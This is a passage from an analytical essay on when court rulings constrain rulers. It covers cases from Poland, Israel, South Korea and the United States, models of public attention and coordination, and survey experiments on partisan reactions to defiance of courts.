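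The movement reached people with no professional interest in the courts. *Network Effects in Democratic Reform* quotes a farmer who reasoned that if Musharraf could do whatever he wanted to the chief justice, "then none of us is safe". In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer needs to reason the same way to join a boycott on someone else's behalf. A Harvard Law Review note, *Pakistani Lawyers Movement* (2010), treats the episode as at least some evidence that judicial power can rest on popular support, whereas much of the literature attributes it to elites' self-interest. *Empowerment without Accountability?* concludes that the benefits went mainly to an unaccountable group of judges and lawyers, so ordinary people may have gained less than the farmer hoped.

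### Poland, 2016

Late in 2015 Poland's new governing party, Law and Justice, passed a law that changed how the Constitutional Tribunal decided cases. The Tribunal ruled the law unconstitutional on 9 March 2016. The Tribunal's rulings take effect when the government publishes them in the official journal. The government refused to publish this one, saying the Tribunal had not followed the procedures in the law it was reviewing.

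Anyone could read the ruling online, but the refusal withheld the official mark by which every official would have known that all the others now had to treat it as law. Activists from Razem, a small left-wing party, responded by projecting the text onto the prime minister's office in Warsaw, and tens of thousands of people marched that weekend. In April the Supreme Court's judges resolved that unpublished rulings were still binding, and the councils of Warsaw and several other cities promised to follow those rulings.

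These efforts gave lower judges and city officials an alternative signal, but the government did not back down. The Tribunal president's term ended that December, and an ally of the governing party took over. The government did not print the March ruling until 2018, when the law in question was no longer in force, and it added a note that the Tribunal had issued the ruling unlawfully.

The protesters had little leverage. They marched mostly at weekends and did not stop the country working, and the next parliamentary election was more than three years away. Many had never supported the government, so it had few of their votes to lose. The government's supporters had less reason to join in, and in April 2016 many families began to receive a generous new child benefit. Supporters who received it were in a similar position to the favoured group in Weingast's game, although they would not have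 called the benefit a bribe.

### Israel, from 2023

Israel's largest confrontation began before any ruling. In January 2023 the government announced plans to limit the High Court's powers and give the governing coalition more control over the choice of judges. Huge weekly protests followed, and many military reservists, including pilots, said they would stop volunteering for duty. On 26 March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had called for a halt. The dismissal was an "incident" in Schelling's sense, and crowds came out that night. The next day the main trade union federation, the Histadrut, called a general strike and departures from the main airport stopped. Netanyahu suspended the legislation that evening.

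Parliament passed one part of the plan that July, a law that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. The High Court struck it down by eight votes to seven on 1 January 2024, when the war in Gaza had largely displaced the protests. The government complained but did not try to enforce the law. Compliance was easy because the ruling, like the acquittals in Hall's theory, did not require ministers to do anything immediately.

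The clearest test came in March 2025, when Israel's cabinet voted to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of the domestic security service. The High Court froze the dismissal within hours, and some ministers said it had no authority to do so. The Israel Business Forum, which represents many of the country's largest companies, threatened to shut down the economy if the government ignored the court, and university heads threatened to strike. These threats are unusually close to what Law's theory requires because they applied only if the government defied the court. A company director could therefore support them without having any view on whether Bar should keep his job.

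Bar announced in April that he would leave, the court ruled in May that his dismissal had been unlawful, and he left in June. That December the court also annulled the government's dismissal of the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara. No one had to carry out the threatened shutdown, so we can't tell whether the threat deterred the government. Ministers may have obeyed because they feared strikes, because security officials would have kept taking orders from Bar, or because he was leaving anyway.

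### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

South Koreans resisted a president before a court had time to rule. Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. Opposition politicians broadcast appeals for help on their way there. Citizens gathered outside and obstructed the soldiers, and some members climbed the fence to get in. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about three and a half hours later.

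South Koreans did not need a judge to tell them what had happened. Their constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, and many people remembered the massacre of protesters in Gwangju under martial law in 1980. Within hours, the Assembly's vote gave soldiers and officials the kind of public signal that a court might otherwise have given. Judges can rarely act that fast. In the United States in 2025, officials had largely dismantled the foreign aid agency before any meaningful litigation took place, according to Democracy Journal.

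Courts mattered more in the months that followed. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with votes from some members of his own party. When investigators came with a court warrant to detain him on 3 January 2025, his security guards blocked them. When investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside. The warrant had the same legal force on both days, but far more police came the second time, and the guards had been told that they could face prosecution.

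The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. The judges attributed the quick end of martial law to the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Their ruling instead settled whether Yoon would return to office, a question that still divided the country. His party accepted the decision, and opposition leader Lee Jae-myung won the election in June. In February 2026, a lower court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

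### Rulings that turn people against the court

A public ruling can also unite people who hate it. In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then under the influence of Law and Justice, ruled that abortion in cases of severe foetal defects was unconstitutional. Such cases had accounted for nearly all legal abortions in the country. Protests began that night, and within a week the police counted about 430,000 people at more than 400 demonstrations in one day. The government put off publishing the ruling, as it had done in 2016 to disregard one it disliked. The protesters won a delay of three months, but the government published the ruling in January 2021 and the ban took effect.

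When Poland's Constitutional Tribunal restricted abortion in October 2020, everyone learned of the change at once, so each opponent could expect others to be just as angry that evening. Protesters also had networks from 2016, when large demonstrations led parliament to reject a stricter abortion bill. In South Korea, supporters of the impeached president, Yoon Suk Yeol, broke into a Seoul courthouse in January 2025 after a judge there approved his continued detention. Even when a court tells people that a ruler has crossed a limit, they may blame the judges instead.

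Some campaigners plan for a court defeat to help their cause, as Depoorter explains in *The Upside of Losing*. Lawyers usually advise a movement to avoid cases it is likely to lose, because a defeat costs money and may set a bad precedent. Depoorter argues that one person's misfortune in a lost case can also show the public what the existing law does. If the judges add that the law leaves them no choice, the pressure moves to legislators.

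Suppose a movement has a 20 percent chance of winning a case. A victory would be worth 10 to it, and a defeat would set a precedent worth −4. On average the case is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4, or −1.2, so the movement should stay out of court. If anger after a defeat would also bring in support worth 3, the average rises to 1.2 and the movement should sue. The named plaintiff would still suffer the defeat, which may put her at odds with the organisation paying her lawyers.

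American gay rights groups used a defeat in this way after 1986, when the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The court overruled that decision in 2003, but much else changed in those 17 years. Depoorter also warns that the process can repeat, because a law that reverses a ruling may mobilise the people who had welcomed the ruling, leaving society more polarised.

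### What an obeyed ruling can prove

The table compares the main rulings against rulers. The third column is a judgment about who could have punished a ruler for defying the court, which is often clearer afterwards than at the time.

| Ruling | Large protests beforehand? | Who could make defiance costly | Did the ruler comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, September 1993 | No | Army | No |
| Ukraine, December 2004 | Yes | Crowds, army, police | Yes |
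| Pakistan, July 2007 | Yes | Lawyers, army | Yes |
| Pakistan, November 2007 | Yes | Army | No |
| Poland, March 2016 | Yes | Officials, voters | No |
| Israel, March 2025 | Yes | Companies, unions, security officials | Yes |
| South Korea, April 2025 | Yes | Yoon's party, police, officials | Yes |

Protest came before every ruling that the ruler obeyed, but also before two that he defied. This suggests that protest helps only when it includes, or can influence, people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Seven rulings are too few to establish this, and because all seven are famous, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary rulings succeed.

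The main problem is that judges choose when to rule against rulers, and a larger sample would not solve it. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that judges in Argentina ruled against governments more often when those governments were losing power. Suppose the public is ready to resist in 50 of 100 disputes. Whatever the court does, rulers back down in 80 percent of those 50 disputes and 20 percent of the other 50. The judges can sense the public mood, so they rule against the ruler in 40 of the first 50 disputes but only 10 of the second 50. Rulers then back down in 34 of the 50 disputes with an adverse ruling and 16 of the 50 without one. A researcher who couldn't measure the public mood would conclude that rulings more than double the chance of a retreat, from 32 to 68 percent, although in this example they have no effect.

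People also choose when to sue. Using interviews in Jordan and Palestine and survey experiments in Egypt and Jordan, Schaaf (2021) found in *Contentious Politics in the Courthouse* that people took an authoritarian state to court when they expected the courts to be powerful and accessible allies. Judges therefore hear only the disputes in which somebody saw a chance of success.

The bias can also run the other way, because the courts that best deter rulers will have issued few dramatic rulings. The best evidence would be a sudden change just after a ruling whose content people had not foreseen. Poland in 2020 comes closest, because crowds appeared within hours. But that ruling also changed the law, so it gave people a new grievance as well as a reason to expect others to protest. The case shows that a ruling can bring people out, but we cannot separate the effect of common knowledge from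 the effect of anger.

Courts may protect democracy mainly in less dramatic ways. In *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?*, Staton, Reenock and Holsinger (2022) argue that judges can make a regime more stable by reducing conflict between elites, even though political pressures limit what judges can do. Staton explains in a summary that the "prudence" in the book's subtitle refers to the prudence that courts encourage in leaders and in the people whose support leaders need, as well as to judges' own caution about picking fights. A leader who expects review may avoid acts that look like violations. When he does something doubtful, a court can help him show that he had a good reason, and the opposition may then accept what he did.

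For example, suppose a president postpones an election after a flood, and the opposition thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the flood is just an excuse. If the court would uphold a genuine postponement 80 percent of the time and a dishonest one 20 percent of the time, its approval raises the opposition's estimate that the president is honest from 50 to 80 percent. The opposition may then wait for the new date instead of asking the army to intervene. The ruling has this effect only because the court might have ruled against the president. Approval from a court that approved everything would leave the estimate at 50 percent.

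Staton and colleagues test their argument with data on all democracies over more than a century. An earlier study by Douglas Gibler and Kirk Randazzo, published in 2011, covered 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that those with established independent courts were less likely to slide towards authoritarian rule. Countries with new courts did not show the same pattern. Stable countries may find it easier to keep their courts independent, so stability probably explains part of this relationship. Even if courts explain the rest, they need not have rallied the public. Party leaders, generals and senior officials follow rulings closely, and a court that influences them could help to preserve a democracy while most citizens pay it little attention.

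## When the public does not notice a ruling

A court that depends on voters or crowds, rather than on a few generals or party leaders, can rally them only if they hear of its rulings. The political scientist Georg Vanberg analyzed how this affects a court's power in a 2001 article and then in a book on Germany.

### Evading a ruling quietly

Governments rarely announce that they are defying a court. It is safer to pass a new law that looks like compliance but changes little. Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, describes a case about public money for political parties. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a fixed payment to every party with at least 2 percent of the vote. Parliament's new law of 1994 paid each party one mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of the first five million votes. Every party with at least five million votes therefore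 got the same extra 1.5 million marks, which differed little from the payment the court had forbidden. Fifteen Social Democrats in parliament refused to vote for the law, and the federal president delayed signing it. But a voter would have had to compare two funding formulas to see what was wrong with the law.

In Vanberg's model, a government weighs what it gains by evading a ruling against the backlash it would face if voters noticed. Suppose the government would gain 3 units from evasion and lose 10 from a backlash. It will evade if it thinks voters have less than a 30 percent chance of noticing. If the court were more popular and the government would lose 15 units from a backlash, it would evade only if the chance were below 20 percent. A court therefore needs both public support and public attention, so even a popular court is weak in cases nobody follows.

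A ruling can get attention but lack public support, as happened in 1995 when the court ruled that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. More than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich against the ruling, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. Bavaria then passed a new law that still put a cross in every classroom but told school principals to look for a compromise if parents objected. In the example above, a government that expected to lose only 2 from a backlash would evade the ruling even if voters were certain to notice.

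Judges can foresee this. Suppose they gain 4 if the government complies with a ruling against it and lose 6, in authority, if it defies the ruling. They then do better to strike down a law only if they think the government is more than 60 percent likely to comply. In obscure cases they may therefore uphold laws they believe are unconstitutional. A government may have a perfect record of obedience because judges avoid the rulings it would ignore.

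### Evidence from German cases

Vanberg tested the argument on decisions from 1983 to 1995 in which one of the court's two eight-judge panels, called senates, reviewed a statute. According to Engel's summary of the results in *Does Efficiency Trump Legality?* (2017), the court was more likely to strike down a statute if it had held an oral hearing, particularly if someone at the hearing called the statute unconstitutional. It was less likely to strike one down in complicated fields such as economic regulation and social insurance, where voters would find it harder to spot an evasion.

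Hüller (2014) argues in *Sind Bundesverfassungsrichter ‚rationale Trottel'?* that ordinary legal reasoning could produce the same pattern. People with a strong case have more reason to want a hearing, while those who expect to lose may prefer to go without one. A heavily criticized law may have more wrong with it, and in a complicated case judges may honestly be unsure what the constitution requires. Hüller adds that the German court is less helpless than the model implies, because it can suspend a law, restore the old one or set temporary rules until parliament acts. Hüller thinks a better test would measure press coverage of each law separately from anything that happened in court.

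Later work treated hearings as a tool judges choose to use. Krehbiel (2016), in *The Politics of Judicial Procedures*, modelled a court that holds hearings to make the public more likely to notice if the government disobeys, and found that the German court's behaviour fitted the model. Krehbiel's dissertation, *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, gives the example of a professor in Hesse who argued that the state paid professors unconstitutionally little. The state and federal governments opposed the claim, and both would have to help carry out a ruling in the professor's favour. The court held a hearing in October 2011 and ruled for the professor the following February.

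Elections may have a similar effect. Krehbiel (2019), in *Elections, Public Awareness, and the Efficacy of Constitutional Review*, argues that people pay more attention as a national election approaches, which makes it safer for judges to rule against the government. The paper presents evidence that the electoral cycle influences the German court's decisions. This pattern is harder to explain by the strength of the legal arguments, although judges may also have other reasons to time a decision around an election. The findings on hearings are more open to Hüller's objection, since a court may hold hearings in cases that were already important or strong.

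In *Judicial Power and Strategic Communication in Mexico* (2010), Jeffrey Staton studied how the Mexican Supreme Court used public relations to promote its decisions. He concluded that the attention a case receives depends partly on what the judges do. Publicity is also risky for a court, because journalists may misreport the decision.

Press releases don't guarantee coverage. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), in *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, examined 202 German senate decisions from 2009 to 2017. The court issued press releases for 171 of them, but only 73 of the 202 (36 percent) received any coverage in a set of 36 newspapers within 100 days. Their statistical model implies that the odds of coverage were about ten times as high when the court had held a hearing, after allowing for factors such as who brought the case and how hard the decision was to read. Newspapers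 may have been interested in many of those cases even without a hearing.

### Who carries a ruling to the public

Few citizens read judgments. They hear about them from journalists, opposition parties and campaign groups, who decide which ones are worth publicising. Grundmanns's *Mobilizing the Public* includes these intermediaries in a model of courts and governments. In the model, if no intermediary watches the case and mobilises people, the government always evades a ruling it dislikes, because evasion has no penalty. If an intermediary does mobilise people, the government complies when the backlash would be at least as bad for it as giving up its policy.

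An intermediary can also make things worse for the court. If the government is willing to accept the backlash, it will evade the ruling anyway, and everyone will see that the court could not stop it. In Grundmanns's model, the court loses w when this happens and r when it takes a position the public dislikes. A court that expects defiance should still rule against the government only if the probability that the public shares its view is above (w + r)/2r. If r is 4 and w is 2, that probability must be above 75 percent. If r is 4 and w is 4 or more, the court should not rule against the government at all. Grundmanns has not yet tested the model on data, but it suggests why a weak court may prefer to go unnoticed.

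Staton and Vanberg argued in 2008 that a court that expects evasion can also write a vague ruling, so that nobody can say for certain whether the government has obeyed. This protects the court's reputation but deprives people of the clear public label that the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model needed before they would risk a boycott.

### When a small loss of attention ends resistance

Vanberg's voters can each punish a government alone and in secret. If each voter who hears of an evasion has a 10 percent chance of deserting the government, it loses the support of 5 percent of voters when half of them hear of it and 4 percent when 40 percent do. A somewhat smaller audience therefore weakens the punishment only a little. It can weaken the punishment much more when people have to act together.

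Suppose resistance succeeds if 30 percent of the public joins, and 70 percent of those who hear of a ruling will join if they expect success. If half the public hears, 35 percent can join and resistance can succeed. If only 40 percent hear, at most 28 percent would join. People who foresee this stay home, so turnout is zero rather than 28 percent. For resistance to succeed, at least 30/70 of the public, or just under 43 percent, must hear of the ruling. A government can therefore prevent resistance by reducing the share who hear from 50 to 40 percent, even though two-fifths of the public still know what it has done.

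People's beliefs about the size of the audience matter too. If half the public has heard of the ruling but they all think only 40 percent have, they will also stay at home. Real people rarely know such figures precisely, and some will accept more risk than others, so turnout would probably fall steeply as the audience shrank, but not drop to zero at a single point.

It is hard to say how often a ruling reaches 43 percent of the public. The US Supreme Court's decision in June 2012 to uphold most of President Barack Obama's health care law did so. In a Pew Research Center survey over the following days, 55 percent of Americans knew the outcome, 15 percent thought the court had rejected most of the law, and 30 percent did not know. News habits have changed since, and few rulings get as much coverage. The German figures suggest that awareness of an ordinary ruling is far lower, since most people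 are unlikely to hear of a decision that no newspaper reports.

People must also notice how the government responds, and the response may come long after the ruling has left the news. Bavaria passed its new crucifix law four months after the court's decision, and the German parliament took two years to replace the party finance law. Someone who remembers that the court ruled against the government may wrongly assume that the government obeyed.

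### How attention fades

A government can spread a large breach over many small acts. In 1983 the American Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one house of Congress could not by itself veto the decisions of executive agencies. Over the next decade, Congress passed more than 200 new statutes containing legislative vetoes, many of which gave the power to committees. That was about 20 a year, and none stood out as the one to resist. Egypt's government had the same advantage when it gradually shrank loaves of bread. But the agencies had largely agreed to these arrangements with Congress, so public inattention may not be the only reason the vetoes survived.

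Courts also issue more rulings than the public can follow. Germany's constitutional court issued 5,733 rulings in 2011, according to Engel, and only 34 came from a full senate. Suppose a country's courts issue 100 important rulings a year and each citizen has time to follow five. If people choose independently and at random, each ruling reaches about 5 percent of them. If every newspaper leads with the same five, those may reach nearly everyone, while the other 95 reach almost nobody. Editors therefore help determine which rulings can rally people. A court can help editors choose by promoting only a few rulings, but when it issues press releases for 171 of 202 decisions, a release does little to show which ones matter.

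People may also stop listening to a court after a government defies it and nothing happens. Law argued that obedience to one ruling makes people expect obedience to the next. By the same reasoning, defiance of one ruling should make them expect more defiance. Suppose half the public hears of a ruling, but they fail to coordinate and the government ignores it. If a tenth of the audience stops following the court after each such failure, 45 percent of the public will hear of the second ruling and about 40 percent of the third. The second ruling could still bring out more than 30 percent of the public, but the third could not. Even those who keep listening have less reason to expect others to join them.

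Defying a court doesn't always discourage public resistance. Pakistan's lawyers, who saw one another at work every day, kept marching after Musharraf defied the Supreme Court in November 2007. People without such contact have to guess whether others still care, and a series of ignored rulings gives them reason to think others don't.

### Whether courts make citizens less watchful

Courts may also reduce the public attention they need. Law & Liberty's *How Judicial Review Creates Incentives for Reckless Legislation* compares judicial review to insurance. Just as an insured driver may take less care, voters and legislators may worry less about the constitution if they expect judges to correct their mistakes. Suppose 45 percent of the public would notice a serious breach without a court, but only 40 percent would once people leave such matters to judges. In the earlier example, the court would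 then have undermined the resistance that protects its rulings.

A ruling is much easier to follow than the conduct it condemns. Perhaps 20 percent of people would work out for themselves that an emergency decree was illegal, while 50 percent would hear that a court had struck it down. Even if having a court made people less inclined to study what the government does, more of them could still learn of its worst breaches.

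Landau (2017), in *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review*, compares two views of how courts relate to outside support. Some scholars treat the two as substitutes, so that a court has nothing to add where politicians and citizens already defend a limit, as in Weingast's game. Others treat them as complements, because judges are unlikely to succeed without political and social support. Landau argues that each view is right about some disputes, and that courts achieve most where outside support is strong enough for a ruling to have an effect but not so strong that the ruling is unnecessary.

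The earlier threshold of 43 percent shows where such disputes might lie. If 60 percent of the public already knows about a breach, people may be able to resist without a ruling. A ruling can bring enough people into the resistance if it raises awareness from 35 to 50 percent, but not if it raises it only from 10 to 30 percent. Landau thinks judges can sometimes also increase their support, for instance by defining broadly who benefits from a decision or by helping civil society groups to organise, but acknowledges that they may struggle to identify the right disputes in advance.

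The claim that judicial review makes people less watchful remains a conjecture, since testing it would take surveys from before and after a court gained that power. There is more evidence that courts depend on public attention. German judges seem to rule against the government more readily when they expect the public to notice, which suggests they think their rulings are less safe when it does not.

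## When the public splits over a ruling, 2018 to 2026

Even a ruling that everyone hears about may not unite people against a ruler, because his supporters may want him to win more than they want him to respect the limit the court set.

### Why a ruler's supporters may not join

Suppose a president closes a government agency that his supporters have long disliked, and a court rules that only the legislature can close it. A supporter may agree with the ruling and still do nothing, because successful resistance would bring the agency back. She is in the same position as the bribed group in Weingast's game, except that the president gave her a policy instead of money.

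Another supporter might turn against the president if she thought he had really broken the law, but she has to decide how much the ruling proves. Suppose she first thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he broke it. If she expects the judges to rule against a guilty president 80 percent of the time and an innocent one 20 percent of the time, an adverse ruling raises her estimate to 63 percent. If she thinks they would rule against this president 80 percent of the time whatever he did, it stays at 30 percent. Now suppose the president appointed the judges himself, and she thinks they would rule against him 40 percent of the time if he were guilty and 5 percent if he were innocent. An adverse ruling then raises her estimate to 77 percent. Judges who seem friendly to the ruler are less likely to rule against him, but more persuasive when they do.

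A supporter who thinks the judges are her opponents also has little reason to defend the court for her own sake, because she doesn't expect it to protect her later and its rulings don't agree enough with her own judgments.

The president can also offer a rival signal by announcing that the judges have exceeded their powers. If two bystanders directed traffic at Schelling's jammed intersection, and drivers from the north followed one while drivers from the west followed the other, the cars would still collide even though both signals were clear. In the same way, the president's opponents may rally around the ruling while his supporters rally around his reply. An official whom the president orders to ignore the court then has to guess whether her colleagues will follow the court or the president.

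### How many supporters have to join

Suppose the public divides evenly between the ruler's supporters and opponents, and resistance succeeds only if half the public joins. If 80 percent of opponents join, they make up 40 percent of the public, so one in five supporters must join to supply the other 10 percent. If only 15 percent of supporters are willing, turnout would be at most 47.5 percent and resistance would fail. Opponents who foresee this will stay home as well.

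The share of supporters needed depends heavily on the other figures:

| Opponents' share of the public | Opponents who join | Supporters who must join |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 5% |

If resistance needed only 30 percent of the public, as in the earlier example about attention, the ruler's opponents would be enough on their own in all four cases. But sometimes the most important help comes from the ruler's own camp, however many opponents there are. South Korea's parliament, for instance, impeached Yoon with votes from his own party.

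### What voters will give up for democratic principles

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, estimated how many people would desert their own party's candidate if the candidate violated a democratic principle. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices, each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, age and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

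Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent on average. When the two candidates combined party and policy as they typically do in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither took an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8 percent when their own party's candidate took one, so about 13.1 percent of those who would otherwise have supported the candidate defected. Ignorance does not explain the low defection rate, since the vast majority of the same people had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic in an earlier survey.

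One explanation comes from Graham and Svolik's model, where a voter dislikes a candidate in proportion to the square of the distance between their policy positions, plus a fixed amount if he is undemocratic. Suppose two candidates stand at 4 and 6 on a ten-point policy scale, and the fixed amount is 4. If both respect democracy, voters above 5 choose the candidate at 6. If he alone is undemocratic, only voters above 6 still prefer him. A voter at exactly 6 agrees with his policy but is indifferent between the two candidates. She loses 4 from his violation if she chooses him, and 4 from the two-point policy distance if she chooses his opponent.

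If the candidates instead stand at 2 and 8, the same violation moves the dividing line only from 5 to about 5.3. With voters spread evenly along the scale, the candidate who commits the violation loses 10 percent of the electorate when the candidates are close together but only about 3 percent when they are far apart. Voters value democracy equally in both cases, but defecting means accepting a much worse policy when the candidates are far apart. The experiment showed a similar pattern. When the candidates' policies were equivalent, 15.9 percent of respondents defected from the undemocratic candidate, and the rate fell substantially as the policies moved apart.

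Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. The day before the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by voting across party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

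If 13.1 percent of the ruler's supporters joined the resistance in the evenly divided public above, the total would reach about 46.6 percent, just short of the threshold. But a hypothetical vote is a poor measure of willingness to resist. Nobody in the experiment had to risk arrest or guess how many others would take part, so far fewer might join a real protest. On the other hand, respondents could punish their own party only by choosing the other one. Some people who would not do that might still join a strike in defence of a court, since they could strike and still vote for their party.

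### Experiments on defying courts

Colombians can ask a judge for a *tutela*, an order requiring officials to remedy a violation of their rights. *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021) tracked a set of these orders to estimate how often officials disobeyed them, then used that estimate in three survey experiments with national online samples. Respondents found the rate highly unacceptable, even when given possible excuses for it. Their reactions also depended on what they had expected. Someone who had assumed that officials ignored nearly every order might find the estimate reassuring, so publicising disobedience won't necessarily make everyone angrier.

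Most people can imagine needing a *tutela* themselves, and the officials who disobey one are not usually leaders they voted for. A dispute between a court and a popular president is a harder test. In *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson studied such disputes in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary during the COVID-19 pandemic. They described their findings in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, an interview with Grossmann (2025).

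Their respondents read about an executive who adopted a legally doubtful policy, such as fast-tracking a vaccine that had not completed the approval process. The researchers randomly varied whether a court upheld the policy or struck it down, and the executive went ahead either way. Americans and Germans were less willing to accept the policy when the court had struck it down. The researchers also varied the party of the executive and of the person who brought the case, and found no evidence that partisanship weakened the effect. A ruling can therefore apparently sway at least some of a leader's own supporters.

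Four experiments in Poland and Hungary, where governments had undermined the courts' independence, found no such effect, even among people who strongly supported the rule of law. A ruling also made no difference to Americans who valued the rule of law least. An objection from a legislature didn't produce the same response as one from a court, which suggests publicity alone is not enough. People seem to respond because they think the judges are independent.

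A court's approval did not make people more willing to accept a policy in any of the four countries. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a ruler could win over the public by filling a court with allies. But it is also some evidence against Staton and colleagues' argument that an honest court can calm the opposition by approving a president's actions. Opposition leaders may, however, pay more attention to such approval than survey respondents do.

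Driscoll and colleagues called their design a best case, because respondents learned about one clear ruling from one national court. They described the effect as small to moderate. In the evenly divided public, suppose 14 percent of the ruler's supporters would resist without a ruling. A ruling would make resistance possible if it persuaded another 6 percent of them, but not if it persuaded only another 3 percent. The survey measured only whether people accepted a policy, and some who reject a policy will do nothing about it.

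The researchers ran another survey in the United States early in 2025. Nelson told Grossmann that President Donald Trump lost no support among Democrats when he defied a court, because they already opposed what he was doing. Trump could lose support only among Republicans, few of whom seemed upset when he challenged the rule of law.

### When an opponent makes the rule

People may also resist a ruling because of who they think is behind it. In *Trump Ante Portas*, Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter (2024) tested a version of this in two experiments with 1,298 supporters and opponents of Trump. Each participant made several choices about money after another participant had ruled out some of the options. In one choice, she could have 30 cents immediately but not a dollar a month later. She could pay 10 cents to restore the missing options.

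In the first experiment, participants paid to lift the restriction 52.3 percent of the time when the person who had imposed it shared their view of Trump, and 61.5 percent of the time when that person held the opposite view, even though the restrictions were identical. The second experiment found a similar but somewhat smaller difference. Participants in the first experiment also rated, on a four-point scale, how much they agreed that the restriction had been imposed to harm them. The average was 2.9 when an opponent had imposed it and 2.1 when someone on their own side had. Once Feldhaus and colleagues accounted for these beliefs about motives, the politics of the person who had imposed the restriction no longer made a difference.

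A larger study found that the rule-setter's party had almost no effect on whether people obeyed. *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) tested 8,340 Americans in May 2024, around the November presidential election, and in April 2025. Participants started with 20 coins and lost one every second until they pressed a key. A rule told them to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds, but pressing earlier carried no penalty. When someone from their own party had set the rule, 52.6 percent obeyed it, compared with 52.3 percent when the rule-setter came from the opposing party. How close people felt to the rule-setter did seem to matter, since 55.7 percent of those who felt close obeyed, compared with 50.3 percent of those who felt distant.

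These results may be consistent. Paying 10 cents to lift a restriction didn't break any rule, and the other participant had chosen to take away options that might have been valuable. In the coin task, pressing the key early plainly broke the rule, which was so arbitrary that participants had little reason to suspect anyone's motives. People may obey a rule out of habit no matter who made it, yet challenge a political opponent's decision if the rules allow it.

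Courts need more from a ruler's supporters than either experiment tested. A supporter who would obey a judge's order may still not join a strike against a president who disobeys one. But if suspicion about motives matters as much as it did in Feldhaus and colleagues' experiments, a court may gain more by convincing people that its judges acted in good faith than by offering more legal arguments.

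### The United States in 2025 and 2026

In his second term, Trump's administration clashed with judges unusually often. According to Tsai and Bugaric's *Can Judicial Resistance Last?*, it faced more than 400 lawsuits by late September 2025. One of the best known involved Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran man living in Maryland. Officials had sent him to a prison in El Salvador despite an order not to remove him. Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to facilitate his return, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of her ruling. Xinis later said she had "gotten nothing" from the administration and invited his lawyers to ask for sanctions.

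Government lawyers argued that the courts were interfering with the president's responsibility for foreign affairs and national security. Trump's aides said on television that the Supreme Court had approved his decision, and that Abrego Garcia should never have been in the country. After a large public outcry, the administration brought Abrego Garcia back, but immediately charged him with human trafficking. His lawyers said the charges were fabricated. The case got plenty of publicity, but people who relied on Trump's aides for their news would have thought the president had won in the Supreme Court.

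The administration's wider record of compliance is also disputed. *Legalistic Noncompliance* argues that the administration resisted many rulings while using legal language to claim it was obeying them, which made its disobedience less noticeable. The UnPopulist's *An Effective Resistance Strategy Against Trump's Constitutional Assaults* (2025), an essay by a lawyer who helped challenge Trump's tariffs, says the administration had obeyed most rulings against it, with a few important exceptions. For example, the administration complied when a judge ordered it to release a Tufts University student arrested after she criticised the war in Gaza.

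The administration generally said it was complying. It appealed some orders, asked for more time to carry out others, and sometimes repeated an action under a different legal authority. Each of these can be a legitimate response to losing a case or a way to evade the ruling, and even specialists found it hard to tell which. Nelson told Grossmann that he and his colleagues, who study courts, couldn't keep track of all the decisions. Voters had the same difficulty judging the German parliament's new formula for party funding, but the United States had dozens of such disputes at once.

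Judges also disagreed with one another. The political scientist Adam Bonica found that lower courts repeatedly ruled against the administration while the Supreme Court often sided with it, as reported in *The Supreme Court is enabling Trump's executive power* (Grossmann, 2025). Some of the decisions the Court overturned came from Republican judges. Each reversal gave Trump's supporters another reason to doubt the next ruling from a lower court. Trump said he would obey "the Supreme Court", while members of his cabinet typically declined to say whether they would obey a ruling by a single judge.

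Krehbiel pointed out that this could make a Supreme Court ruling against Trump more persuasive to Republicans, because he had appointed several of the justices. In February 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. Two of his appointees were in the majority. Trump attacked the decision, but the government stopped collecting those tariffs and he introduced new ones under another law. Because he didn't openly defy the court, we can't tell how many of his supporters would have turned against him if he had.

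### What Americans told pollsters and what they did

Large majorities of Americans say a president should obey the courts. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by The UnPopulist, 78 percent of respondents, including a large majority of Republicans, said Trump had to follow all court orders. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree*, which reports polling with YouGov, also found strong agreement among Republicans and overwhelming agreement among Democrats and independents that he should respect court rulings.

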